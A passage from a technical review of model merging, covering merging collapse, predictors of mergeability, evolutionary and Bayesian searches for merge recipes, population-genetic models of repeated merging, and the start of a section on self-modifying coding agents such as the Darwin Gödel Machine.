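Wang and colleagues suggest using the formula for planning. A builder measures the loss with one, two and four experts, fits the curve, and uses it to estimate when adding experts stops being worthwhile. The forecasts were close in the paper's tests, but each of the three points was an average over many merges. Nine experts can form 36 pairs and 126 sets of four. The formula predicts the average loss over such sets, not the loss of the particular merge a builder plans.

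The curves also start from a random expert, not the right specialist. In the algebra test, eight of the nine single experts had trained on other subjects, so the falling curve does not mean that a merge beats the algebra expert at algebra. On ordinary benchmarks, scores levelled off after about three experts and varied much more from set to set, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the formula holds for these benchmarks. Even an accurate forecast of the average can miss a single task on which the merged model fails badly.

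### Merging collapse

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied *merging collapse*, a severe loss of performance after merging models that each worked alone. For every task, they measured the merged model's loss as a percentage of the specialist model's score, so a fall from 80 to 60 counts as a 25% loss.

They picked 64 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection covering many language tasks. They formed 25 random groups of eight and merged each group by averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score. Every task stayed within 10% of its original score in only one group.

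These figures describe the worst of eight tasks, so individual tasks need not collapse often. If each task had a one-in-eight chance of collapsing, about 66% of random groups of eight would contain at least one collapse. In one group merged by averaging, six tasks lost between 0.6% and 17%, one gained 17%, and one lost 78%. The average loss was 13%, so the collapse is hard to see from the average.

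Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5 families separately on each of eight tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding. They then merged each base model's eight specialists by five methods. In one of the tasks, WNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, which usually depends on what a pronoun refers to. The Qwen2.5-7B specialist for WNLI got 78.9% right. The merged model got 19.7% with averaging, 16.9% with TIES, 21.1% with SLERP, 22.5% with task arithmetic and 43.7% with DARE.

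The merged model may have used another task's labels on WNLI. If it had simply lost the ability to do the task, it would have scored around 50%, the same as guessing. In Hugging Face's version of GLUE, the label for "follows" is 1 in WNLI but 0 in RTE, a very similar task in the same merge. A model that applied RTE's labels to WNLI would get most answers wrong even if it correctly identified which sentences follow.

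On QQP, which tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing, the Qwen2.5-7B specialist scored 88.0%, while the merged models from all five methods scored exactly 63.2%. About 63% of the question pairs in QQP's validation set are not duplicates, so a model that always answers "no" would get this score. Cao and colleagues' measure counts the drop as a 28% loss, although the skill seems to have disappeared entirely. Under DARE, scores on two other tasks fell to 0.0%, which suggests that the merged model no longer gave answers in the expected form. Further fine-tuning might easily fix confused labels or formats, but a percentage loss does not distinguish such confusion from a real loss of skill.

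Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the merging method. They used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them. For the GLUE merges, the probability that differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance was about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for tasks and 0.575 for methods.

The tasks clearly matter, but the evidence that the merging method doesn't matter is weak. Averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP gave almost identical scores, so only about three of the five methods were distinct. The test for differences between methods also treats the large differences between tasks as random variation, which can hide a real effect. DARE was worse than the others on several models, with an average loss of 62.6% on Qwen2.5-7B against 17.4% for averaging. The conclusion that the method doesn't matter is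 better supported for methods that resemble averaging than for merging in general.

### The bound on hidden states

Cao and colleagues attribute collapse to the distance between the parents' hidden states. For a given input and layer, each parent's hidden state is a point in d-dimensional space. The merged model's hidden state is also a single point, so it cannot be close to all the parents' points if they are far apart. The *diameter* Δ is the largest distance between any two parents' points, averaged over inputs. The *distortion* of a merge is the squared distance from its point to the farthest parent's point.

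Their introduction states that no merge made by weighted averaging can have a distortion below

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

This reverses the underlying theorem. Heinrich Jung proved in 1901 that any set of points at most Δ apart fits inside a ball of radius Δ × √(d / (2(d + 1))). The expression above is the square of this radius, so it is an upper limit on the distortion of the best-placed centre, not a lower one. With two parents, for example, the midpoint is Δ/2 from each, which gives a distortion of Δ²/4. For a language model with thousands of dimensions, the expression gives almost Δ²/2, nearly twice as much.

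Only the worst arrangement of models reaches Jung's limit. In two dimensions this is an equilateral triangle, whose centre has a distortion of Δ²/3, and in three it is a regular tetrahedron, whose centre has a distortion of 3Δ²/8. In d dimensions it takes d + 1 models, all equally far apart. With thousands of dimensions, that would mean merging thousands of models, which builders never do. For n parents, the limit is Δ² × (n − 1) / 2n, or 0.44Δ² for eight.

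For every set of tasks, the distortion is at least Δ²/4, the same value as in the proof at the end of the paper. The two most distant parents are Δ apart, so any point must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. The smallest possible distortion for eight parents is therefore between 0.25Δ² and 0.44Δ², depending on how their points are arranged.

Jung's limit applies to merging only if the merged model's hidden state is the weighted average of the parents' hidden states. Cao and colleagues derive this from linear mode connectivity, but that property concerns the models' error, and two models can have equal error with very different hidden states. They also assume that every mixture of the parents has a low training loss, which would largely rule out the collapse they want to explain. The lower limit needs neither assumption, but it applies to any single model, including one trained on all the tasks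 together, which may do all of them well. A large distance between hidden states therefore does not prove that two tasks cannot be combined.

Comparing the parents' hidden states could still help predict losses from merging. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists for GLUE and compared the parents' last-layer hidden states on five examples from each task. Greater similarity correlated with smaller losses for every merging method except DARE (p between 0.001 and 0.006). Four measures of conflict between the task vectors, including how often their signs differ, did not correlate significantly with the losses.

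For groups of eight, they scored each task's difficulty as 1 divided by its average similarity to the other tasks. WNLI scored 4.89 and the other GLUE tasks between 1.47 and 2.51. When they replaced the worst task in one Lots-of-LoRAs group with lower-scoring tasks, the group's worst loss fell from 71% to 18% in one trial and 19% in another. They did not compare this with a random replacement, which might often have worked too, since most tasks don't collapse.

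The score also missed some failures. In another group, a task with a score of only 1.94 lost 40% under averaging, while one with 2.78 lost 9%. Because the scale is relative, the most distant pair in a group always gets a similarity of zero, even if the two would merge well.

### Does mergeability belong to the model or to the combination?

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, argue that mergeability is mainly a trait of the individual model update. They define an adapter's mergeability as its average performance on its own task after merging with other randomly chosen adapters. In their main experiment, they found 824 factual multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong, and trained a separate adapter for each on the relevant Wikipedia page. This corrected the answer in 639 cases. They then merged each successful adapter with 50 others, repeating the process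 several times, using KNOTS, a method that aligns the singular components of adapters before combining them.

Many more facts survived every merge or survived none than would be expected if all facts had the same chance of surviving. Facts were most likely to survive when the base model already gave the correct answer nearly as much probability as the wrong answer it ranked highest. Rahamim and colleagues found a similar pattern with 81 adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs. Tasks that the base model already did well had higher scores after merging.

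The Lots-of-LoRAs result comes partly from how performance was measured. Averaging eleven adapters leaves only a small part of each one's changes, so the merged model may behave much like the base model. If the base model already scored 90% on a task, the merged model could score close to 90% without keeping anything from that task's adapter. The experiment with single facts avoids this problem because the base model had answered every question wrong.

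To test whether the partners matter, Rahamim and colleagues merged adapters that had a perfect mergeability score with adapters of low, medium or high mergeability. The facts survived about equally well in each case. But the perfect-scoring adapters had that score because they had survived every earlier merge with random partners, so they were the least likely to be sensitive to the choice of partner. Adapters with middling scores would have made a harder test.

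Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned an image model, CLIP, on 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and TSV-Merge. Before merging, they compared the two models in each pair on 28 measures, such as the angle between their task vectors, the overlap of their singular vectors and the similarity of their responses to the same images. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to predict the accuracy each pair retained, and tested it on pairs involving a task left out of the fitting.

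Predictions correlated with results at 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the version of CLIP. The most useful measures also varied by method. One measure of how similarly the models respond to images had a correlation of 0.57 with success under TSV-Merge but −0.08 under TIES. The most consistent warning sign was a large distance between the models' gradients (the slopes of their errors with respect to their weights). Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model's mergeability depends on both the merging method and the model it is merged with.

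The experiments behind these claims differ in several ways.

| | Rahamim and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly language-model adapters | Image classifiers | Language models and adapters |
| Parents per merge | 51 for facts, 11 for tasks | 2 | 8, and 2 for some tests |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on one adapter's task | Share of accuracy kept, averaged over both tasks | Share of the score lost on each task |
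| Conclusion | The update matters most | Method and partner matter | The task matters, the method hardly does |

The number of parents probably explains much of the disagreement about partners. One random set of 50 partners has much the same average effect as another, so the differences between merges come mainly from the adapter under test. In a merge of two, however, the single partner supplies half of the combined change. Wang and colleagues' finding that random sets give more similar results as they grow supports this explanation. So does an experiment in Rahamim and colleagues' appendix, where adapters with higher mergeability did better in large merges but not in merges of only about five. Treating mergeability as a trait of the update is therefore reasonable for large merges but not for pairs.

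Zhou and colleagues average the retained accuracy of both tasks, so readers cannot tell from their results which parent's skill suffered. Their pairs also rarely collapsed, keeping on average between 84% (with TIES) and 98% (with TSV-Merge) of their accuracy, so the predictions mostly concern differences between fairly successful merges. The range does show that the method can matter a good deal, even with the same parents. Rahamim and colleagues found that adapters which merged well with KNOTS also tended to merge well with TIES and averaging, but with plain averaging the link to the base model's knowledge disappeared.

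The type of model may also matter, but these experiments cannot separate its effect from that of the other differences. A better test would merge the same models in groups of different sizes, using several methods, and calculate how much of the variation in each parent's retained skill comes from the parent, its partners and the method.

All three groups found that comparing models' weights directly does little to predict how well the models will merge. Rahamim and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 between a fact adapter's mergeability and the size of its changes to the weights. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, no measure based only on the size or direction of the task vectors correlated more strongly than 0.21 with success. Measures of how the models process inputs generally predicted success better, in both image and language models.

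### What a builder can check before merging

Two checks take little effort. The builder can run the base model on each parent's task, because Rahamim and colleagues' results suggest that skills the base model lacked are the most fragile. The builder can also look for adapters with unusually large changes. In the Lots-of-LoRAs experiment, the least mergeable adapters had changes about twice as large as the others', although size did not help rank the rest.

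Comparing hidden states requires running each parent once on a few examples from every task. Comparing gradients takes more computation because it also requires calculating the slopes of the error. Zhou and colleagues recommend gradient comparison as a first screening for any merging method. However, the distance between gradients with respect to the weights had correlations of only −0.06 to −0.26 with success, so on its own it explains less than 7% of the variation. It is useful mainly in combination with other measures.

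If these checks identify a fragile parent, the builder can leave it out or give it more weight. Rahamim and colleagues gave larger weights to adapters for tasks the base model did badly. In a merge of four adapters, the two fragile tasks kept more of their performance and the other two lost little or nothing. Builders who train the parents themselves can also try to make them easier to merge. When Zhou and colleagues penalised large gradients during fine-tuning, the merged pairs kept 0.4 percentage points more of their accuracy on average, although pairs merged with TIES did slightly worse.

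Even with all 28 of Zhou and colleagues' measures, the predictions correlate with the outcome at 0.45 to 0.70, so they account for only 20% to 49% of the variation. Those figures are for pairs of image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues describe larger merges as a significant challenge for their approach.

Merging by formula needs no training, so a trial merge is often the most informative check. The builder should test the merged model on each parent's task separately, compare each score with that parent's and the base model's, and read some of the wrong answers to see whether the model has lost a skill or only confused the labels. But both trial merges and measurements made before merging cover only the tasks for which the builder has examples.

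## Letting a search algorithm find the merge

Merging formulas leave the builder with settings to choose, and trying them all by hand soon becomes impractical. Ten values for each of six settings already make a million combinations. An evolutionary search automates the trial and error in a loop loosely modelled on natural selection:

1. Generate a batch of candidates, each a complete list of settings.
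2. Build the merged model for each candidate and test it on a set of tasks. The result is the candidate's fitness score.
3. Discard the candidates with low scores.
4. Change or combine the remaining candidates to get the next batch.
5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out, and keep the best candidate.

The algorithm uses only the merged models' scores, not the slopes of the error, so the builder can use any measure that produces a number, such as the share of maths problems answered correctly.

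### How CMA-ES works

A common choice of algorithm is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). With two settings, the possible candidates form a map, and their scores are the height of the ground. The algorithm can find the height at any point only by measuring it. It scatters a cloud of points around a starting position, measures them and ranks them by height. Then it moves the centre of the cloud towards the highest points and stretches the cloud in the directions where those points lay, so the next batch explores more in those directions. It enlarges the cloud to travel faster when several moves in a row go the same way, and shrinks it to search more finely when the moves cancel each other out.

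Each candidate is x = m + σy, where m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its size, and y is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. A covariance matrix stores the shape of that distribution by recording how every pair of settings varies together, so n settings require n² entries. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) report in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* that the computation grows with the cube of n. CMA-ES can therefore tune the settings of a merge, but not a large model's billions of weights directly.

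### Evolutionary Model Merge

Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced Evolutionary Model Merge in 2024. They wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, and started from three models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B: the Japanese model Shisa Gamma and the English maths models WizardMath and Abel.

The final test was 250 school maths problems in Japanese, from a translated part of the benchmark GSM8K. An answer counted as correct only if the last number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues translated the other 1,069 problems in GSM8K's test set and used them for the fitness score. They avoided its training set because the maths models had already trained on it, which would have distorted the scores.

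In their weight search, Akiba and colleagues combined three parents with DARE and TIES. Each parent had two settings, one for how strongly it counted and one for the share of its task vector to keep. With six settings, CMA-ES tests nine candidates per generation, so the limit of 1,000 trials allowed about 111 generations. They also tried separate settings for different groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to having too little data.

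The table shows the results and the average score on nine general Japanese tasks. The last row is the best result from fine-tuning a parent model on the same 1,069 problems.

| Model | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (English maths) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (English maths) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Weight search | 52.0 | 70.5 |
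| Layer-path search | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| TIES, untuned | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, untuned | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Layer stacking, untuned | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The parents scored low partly because an answer with correct reasoning counted as wrong if the reasoning was in English. WizardMath scores 83.2% on GSM8K in English. The merge therefore produced a model that could do in Japanese some of the math its parents could already do in English. This is still useful, and neither the untuned merges nor fine-tuning achieved as much.

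The untuned merges used settings from a popular tutorial, tried once. Comparing them with the searched merges shows that settings matter a great deal. It does not show that CMA-ES finds good settings better than a simpler search would, because Akiba and colleagues did not test random settings with the same budget.

### Searching for a path through the layers

The second search keeps the weights fixed and looks for a path through the parents' layers, which automates the layer stacking that hobbyists did by hand. If the parents have M layers in total and the path has T steps, each step can use any layer or none, giving (M + 1)^T possible paths. Two 32-layer parents and 60 steps give 65⁶⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸, possible paths.

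Akiba and colleagues found in early trials that paths that repeated or reordered layers from early in the model tended to work badly, so they fixed the order. All of the first parent's layers come first, then all of the second's, and the whole sequence repeats r times. If the parents have M layers in total, this gives T = M × r slots. The search only decides whether to include or skip each slot, which leaves 2^T paths. With M = 64 and r = 3, T is 192 and there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ paths. The search tested only 12,800 candidates (100 generations of 128). To avoid testing many stacks that output nonsense, they started from paths that were likely to run through the first parent in its normal order.

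To reduce the mismatch between layers that were not trained together, the search also learns a scaling factor W_ij, which multiplies the hidden state as it passes from layer i to layer j. For 64 layers, this adds 4,096 numbers. When Akiba and colleagues set all the factors in the finished model to 1, its performance fell by more than 20 percent. In a similar experiment with 13-billion-weight models, the weight-merged model scored 31.2 before the path search. Adding the path search raised the score to 34.0 with scaling but lowered it to 26.4 without scaling. Scaling did not help when one of the parents had been fine-tuned for much longer.

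The best result, 55.2, came from running the path search on the weight-merged model and Shisa Gamma. The combined model solved eight more problems out of 250 than the weight-merged model, and it has about 10 billion weights instead of 7 billion. Its lead depends on the prompts. On the same kind of maths problems with different prompts, in the general Japanese suite, the weight-merged model scored 50.0 and the combined model 40.0.

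### What got worse, and what irrelevant parents do

The weight-merged model had a higher average on the nine general Japanese tasks than any of its parents, but it did clearly worse than Shisa Gamma on one of them, JNLI. This task asks whether one Japanese sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Shisa Gamma scored 72.1, the weight-merged model 65.7 and the combined model 50.3. On MARC, which asks whether a product review is positive or negative, Shisa Gamma scored 94.6 and the model from the path search alone scored 53.5. Neither task was part of the fitness score, so the search did not select against these losses.

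Akiba and colleagues also tested the effect of including unsuitable parents. They added up to eight Mistral models with no connection to Japanese or maths, such as a German model and a biomedical one. With so many parents, they had to rescale the parents' strengths to a fixed total. The maths score was 50.0 with no irrelevant models, 46.8 with one or two, 48.4 with four and 40.8 with eight. The search can therefore reduce the influence of some unsuitable parents, but someone still has to include the useful ones.

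The version with no irrelevant models used the same three parents as the original merge and differed only in the rescaling. It solved five fewer maths problems, a negligible difference, but its general Japanese average was 65.9 instead of 70.5. Two recipes can therefore score almost equally well in the search and still produce models that differ noticeably on other tasks.

### Populations that recombine over generations

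Akiba and colleagues' weight search keeps the parent models fixed and changes only the merging recipe. Other methods merge models within a population and use the merged models as the next parents.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, describe such a method, called GENOME. They trained ten adapters for Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, each on a different kind of data, and mixed random pairs to form a starting population of ten. A validation set of 200 examples from the target task provided the fitness scores. Each of ten rounds then had three stages:

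- **Crossover** merges two parents, chosen with probabilities proportional to their fitness f. The child's weights are w_child = t × w₁ + (1 − t) × w₂, where t = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂).
- **Mutation** picks each model with a probability of 30% and adds small random numbers to about a fifth of its weights.
- **Selection** keeps the best models and fills the remaining places at random, again favouring high scores.

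For example, if two parents score 60 and 40, each of the child's weights is 60% of the first parent's value plus 40% of the second's. Like other averages, this dilutes each parent's changes.

GENOME's gains were mainly in reasoning. It raised the score on GSM8K from 40.8 for the best single adapter to 49.3, and on DROP, a test of reasoning about passages of text, from 30.4 to 35.3. On the parts of the benchmark MMLU-Pro that depend on knowledge of subjects such as law and history, it scored 27.5, slightly below the best adapter's 27.9. This makes sense because recombining adapters adds no new facts.

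Zhang and colleagues' largest reported improvement, 54.8%, comes from an extended version of their method called GENOME+. This is a relative gain on DROP, from 30.4 to 47.1, and it requires combining the answers of the three best models, which means running three models for every question. Without this step, the score was 37.0. Most of the benefit came from testing candidates and keeping the good ones, since replacing selection with a random choice lowered GENOME+'s performance by 14.7% on average over three benchmarks, while removing crossover lowered it by only 3.7% and removing mutation by 4.7%.

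### Competition and attraction

Abrantes and colleagues, also at Sakana AI, tried to keep the models in a population different from one another. Their method, M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), changes how the search scores and pairs models and where it divides their weights.

Models compete for a limited number of points on each test problem. If s_ij is model i's score on problem j, c_j is the number of points available and z_j is the sum of all the models' scores on that problem, then:

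fitness of model i = sum over all problems j of s_ij × c_j / z_j

Models that solve a one-point problem split the point equally, so ten solvers get a tenth of a point each, while a sole solver gets the whole point. A model with a rare skill can therefore survive even if its overall accuracy is mediocre, and nobody has to define in advance which differences between models are worth keeping.

The search picks the first parent by this fitness. It picks the second by "attraction", which adds up how much better a possible partner does on the problems where the first parent does badly, with problems that few models solve counting more. To merge the pair, it chooses a random split point in the list of weights and a mixing ratio. For example, the child might take 70% from the first parent and 30% from the second before the split, and the reverse after it. The splits accumulate over many generations,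 so the builder doesn't have to decide which groups of weights to mix separately.

Abrantes and colleagues used M2N2 to combine a maths model with an agent trained to shop on a simulated website. They gave each method in the comparison 1,000 evaluations.

| Model | GSM8K (maths) | WebShop (shopping) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath 7B v1.0 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol 7B | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
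| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES, one setting per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

M2N2 has the best average of the merges, but it scores only 40.2 on maths, compared with 74.2 for the maths model it was merged from. Keeping both parents and sending each task to the right one would give an average of 81.6, though the merge is more convenient and takes half the memory. The benefit of attraction is also doubtful here, since the difference of half a point is smaller than the variation between the three runs of each method.

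In another experiment, a merged model kept an ability that the fitness score did not measure. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators, three trained mainly on English prompts and one on Japanese, and used only Japanese captions for the fitness score. The merged model still understood English, and it produced more similar images for a Japanese caption and its English translation than any of its parents did.

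### Cheaper searches

Testing candidates takes more compute than any other part of the search. Akiba and colleagues' weight search tested 1,000 candidates on 1,069 problems each, which meant generating over a million answers. Researchers have since tried to test fewer candidates and use fewer problems per candidate.

Crisostomi presents MERGE³, a method that reduces the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50 using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. The theory describes each question by its difficulty and by how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. A few well-chosen questions are then enough to estimate how a model would do on the whole test, though a rare failure is less likely to show up when each candidate answers fewer questions. *MERGE³* (2025) came with a software library for such searches, which *Mergenetic* (2025) describes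 in more detail. The library combines MergeKit's formulas with several standard evolutionary algorithms and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of candidates that need testing. After each test, it fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks a candidate with a high predicted score, high uncertainty or both. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to merge models for following instructions, maths and, in some experiments, programming. It keeps the scores separate instead of averaging them, and searches for the *Pareto front*, the set of merges that cannot be improved on one score without losing on another. The builder can then choose among the available trade-offs.

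The searches were compared by how much of the space of possible scores each front covers. With two skills and minimum scores of 0.32 and 0.64, a merge that scores 0.60 and 0.80 covers a rectangle of 0.28 × 0.16 ≈ 0.045, and further merges on the front add to this area. The search used 30% of each benchmark, and the final comparison used the remaining 70%.

Bayesian optimisation beat random search in 11 of 12 comparisons. With a single mixing ratio to tune, it made almost no difference (0.0659 against 0.0664 for random search with Qwen3-4B). With more settings, the difference could be large. When Agarwal and colleagues merged three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with TIES, Bayesian optimisation reached 0.0429 and random search only 0.0055. The Bayesian runs had between 4 and 18 trials beyond the 100 that each method received, too few to explain such a gap.

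*SLIM* (2026) avoids a long search altogether. It assumes that the score is a quadratic function of the models' shares in the merge, which must add up to one. For T models, such a function has T(T + 1)/2 unknown numbers, and testing each model alone and each pair in equal shares is enough to determine them. Eight models need 36 tests. Suppose two models score 60 and 40, and their equal mixture scores 58, which is 8 points above the midpoint. The predicted score with a share w for the first model is then:

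60w + 40(1 − w) + 4 × 8 × w(1 − w)

The predicted score peaks at 61.1 when w = 0.81. *SLIM* reports accurate predictions of the average score for mixtures of eight models. The method depends on the score changing smoothly with the models' shares, but an average can change smoothly even when the score for one skill collapses.

### How a population stalls

Merging needs parents that differ, but each merge makes the models in the population more alike. If every child is the plain average of two randomly chosen parents, the variance of each weight across a large population halves every generation, leaving about 3% after five generations. Selection speeds this up, because the children of a few successful models replace those of the other models.

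Abrantes and colleagues measured the effect in their experiment with the maths and shopping models by recording how evenly the population was split on each problem between models that solved it and models that failed. Under the ordinary genetic algorithm, the split soon disappeared because the population had converged on a single solution. The share of problems that at least one model could solve also fell, so some skills had vanished from the population and no later merge could recover them. With competition for points, the population stayed varied for longer, and the algorithm still removed weak models.

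Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in the weights. They define *kinship* as the correlation between two models' task vectors. Starting from three versions of Mistral-7B with almost no kinship, they repeatedly merged the best models available. The average score on three benchmarks reached 68.72 in the second generation and did not rise further, while kinship between the models being merged climbed above 0.9. In a second run, they also merged the best model with the one that had the lowest kinship to it, and the average reached 69.13.

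That is a small gain from a single run, and it was measured on the same benchmarks that guided the merging. Distant partners are risky as well. Two merges with a kinship of nearly 0.6 scored about 61, well below the best model at the time. Hu and colleagues found that kinship predicted the size of the change after a merge better than it predicted whether the change would be a gain or a loss.

### A population-genetic framework

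In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) models such populations with the mathematics biologists use for inheritance. In this framework, merging corresponds to sexual reproduction, training on a single parent's output corresponds to asexual reproduction, and fresh real data corresponds to immigration. Gilestro tested the ideas both in simulations without neural networks and on trained models.

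The basic simulation represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with a frequency p. A child model learns from n samples of its parent's output, so rare items can disappear by chance. Diversity H is the probability that two random samples are different items, or 1 − Σp². Each generation multiplies it by 1 − 1/n on average, so with 200 samples, half the diversity is lost after about 138 generations. If each generation also receives m real samples, and m is small compared with n, diversity settles at about 2m / (2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of that diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large n is. Protecting a particular rare item takes far more real samples. An item that makes up a ten-thousandth of the real data has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 real samples.

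Another simulation followed 60 artificial agents for 80 generations. Each agent was a string of 12 genes whose effects depended on one another. When Gilestro removed the mechanism that preserves diversity, the population settled too early on a poor solution. Without recombination, it got stuck in solutions that no small change could improve. When agents earned points for agreeing with one another rather than for being right, they converged on a wrong answer, though Gilestro notes that this failure follows directly from the scoring rule.

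The tests on trained models partly support this account. A network that draws handwritten digits was retrained fifteen times on its own drawings, and its output went from thirty kinds of digit to a single blurred shape. When about 10% of the data in each generation was real, all thirty kinds survived. This confirms that retraining a model on its own output can reduce diversity, but the test involved no merging.

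The main test of repeated merging used three lines of descent from one language model with 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, every line trained on a new skill and on its old ones. Lines that never merged ended with an accuracy of 0.80 over the six skills. Lines that had to merge with another line in every generation kept pace with them for three generations and then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended at 0.66. Lines that could reject a merge when it lowered their score did so more and more often until they stopped merging, and they ended at 0.79. Lines that followed a fixed rule to stop merging early did equally well.

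This experiment measured accuracy, not diversity, so it does not show that the lines failed because they had become too similar. Gilestro first suspected conflicting answer formats, since one skill required "yes" or "no" and another "1" or "2" for a similar choice between two options. But the collapse came late whether these skills were placed in the first or last generations, and in one version it began before the lines had learned them. Its timing followed the number of generations. Adapters in later generations were older and also held more skills, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

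Conflicting formats did matter in single merges. Gilestro merged 39 pairs of adapters and found that the more often two parents disagreed on the same questions, the more accuracy the merge lost (a correlation of 0.45). This fits with Cao and colleagues' merges, where confused labels probably ruined performance on WNLI. The similarity of the parents' weight changes was a less reliable predictor. Its correlation with the loss was 0.60 at first, but fell to 0.03 once Gilestro included pairs that shared training data without conflicting.

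### A recipe without a reason

A search returns a list of numbers and a score, with no explanation of why those numbers work. In Akiba and colleagues' best weight merge, the three parents' strengths added up to nearly 2, compared with 1 in a plain average. The search also kept a much larger share of the Japanese model's task vector than of the other two. Akiba and colleagues suggest that this model's long additional training made its changes harder to thin out, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' findings on DARE. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it.

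The layer paths are harder to interpret, and Akiba and colleagues say they do not fully understand why these merges work. In one path for 13-billion-weight models, the search skipped layer 30 of the maths model. Removing that layer from the original maths model raised its score from 8% to 10%, and the researchers concluded that path search works partly by removing harmful layers. But that increase is only five more problems solved out of 250, and the merged model scored 23.2%, so most of the gain remains unexplained.

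A builder who sets the numbers by hand may not understand the result either, but usually has a reason for each choice, such as giving a parent more weight because it is fragile. That reason suggests what to check if the model misbehaves. A search also explores combinations a person would not think to try, and it exploits any weakness in the fitness score. In the Japanese maths test, for example, the last number in the output counted as the answer, so a correct number after faulty reasoning earned full marks. The winner's score on the problems used in the search is also likely to be inflated, because it was selected as the highest of many.

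Adding objectives to the search helps only with abilities that the builder thinks to measure. An easy way to learn more is to run the search several times from different random starting points and compare the best model from each run on tasks outside the fitness score. If these models do equally well on the target task but differ widely on the others, the fitness score does not constrain those other abilities, and the builder needs to test them in whichever model is released.

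## Agents that rewrite their own code

A self-modifying agent creates the next candidate by editing its own code, whereas the candidates in a search for a good merge play no part in running the search. The new version of the agent can then edit itself. If each version is better at making such edits than the last, the improvements could build on one another.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed the bad rules. Without such a user, a self-improving program needs another way to tell good changes from bad ones.

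### Waiting for a proof

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Its initial software contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever is known about its environment. It also contains a utility function, which measures how well the machine achieves its goal, and a proof searcher, which generates new programs, each paired with a possible proof. The machine switches to a new program when the searcher finds a valid proof that switching would increase expected utility. The new program may even remove the proof searcher, as Schmidhuber explains in *2006* (2007).

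The proof has to compare switching now with continuing to search, so the machine doesn't accept a small improvement if waiting for a better one has a higher expected utility. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, within the limits of what the machine can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may miss useful changes.

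Agents built on language models face a more practical obstacle. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that the benefit of adding a code-search tool, for example, depends on the model's training and on the task, and that a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A more powerful theorem prover would not solve this, because although the weights define the model exactly, nobody has axioms from which to derive how well it will handle new tasks or which tasks its users will bring. For a fixed list of tasks, the practical way to find out whether a change helps is to run the agent on them.

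### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with such tests. It starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views whole files or overwrites them. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats six steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give the parent's code and the log of a task it failed to a separate model, OpenAI's o1.
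3. Have o1 propose one general improvement and write it up as a request to a programmer.
4. Have the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code.
5. Test the resulting child on programming tasks.
6. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and discard it otherwise.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

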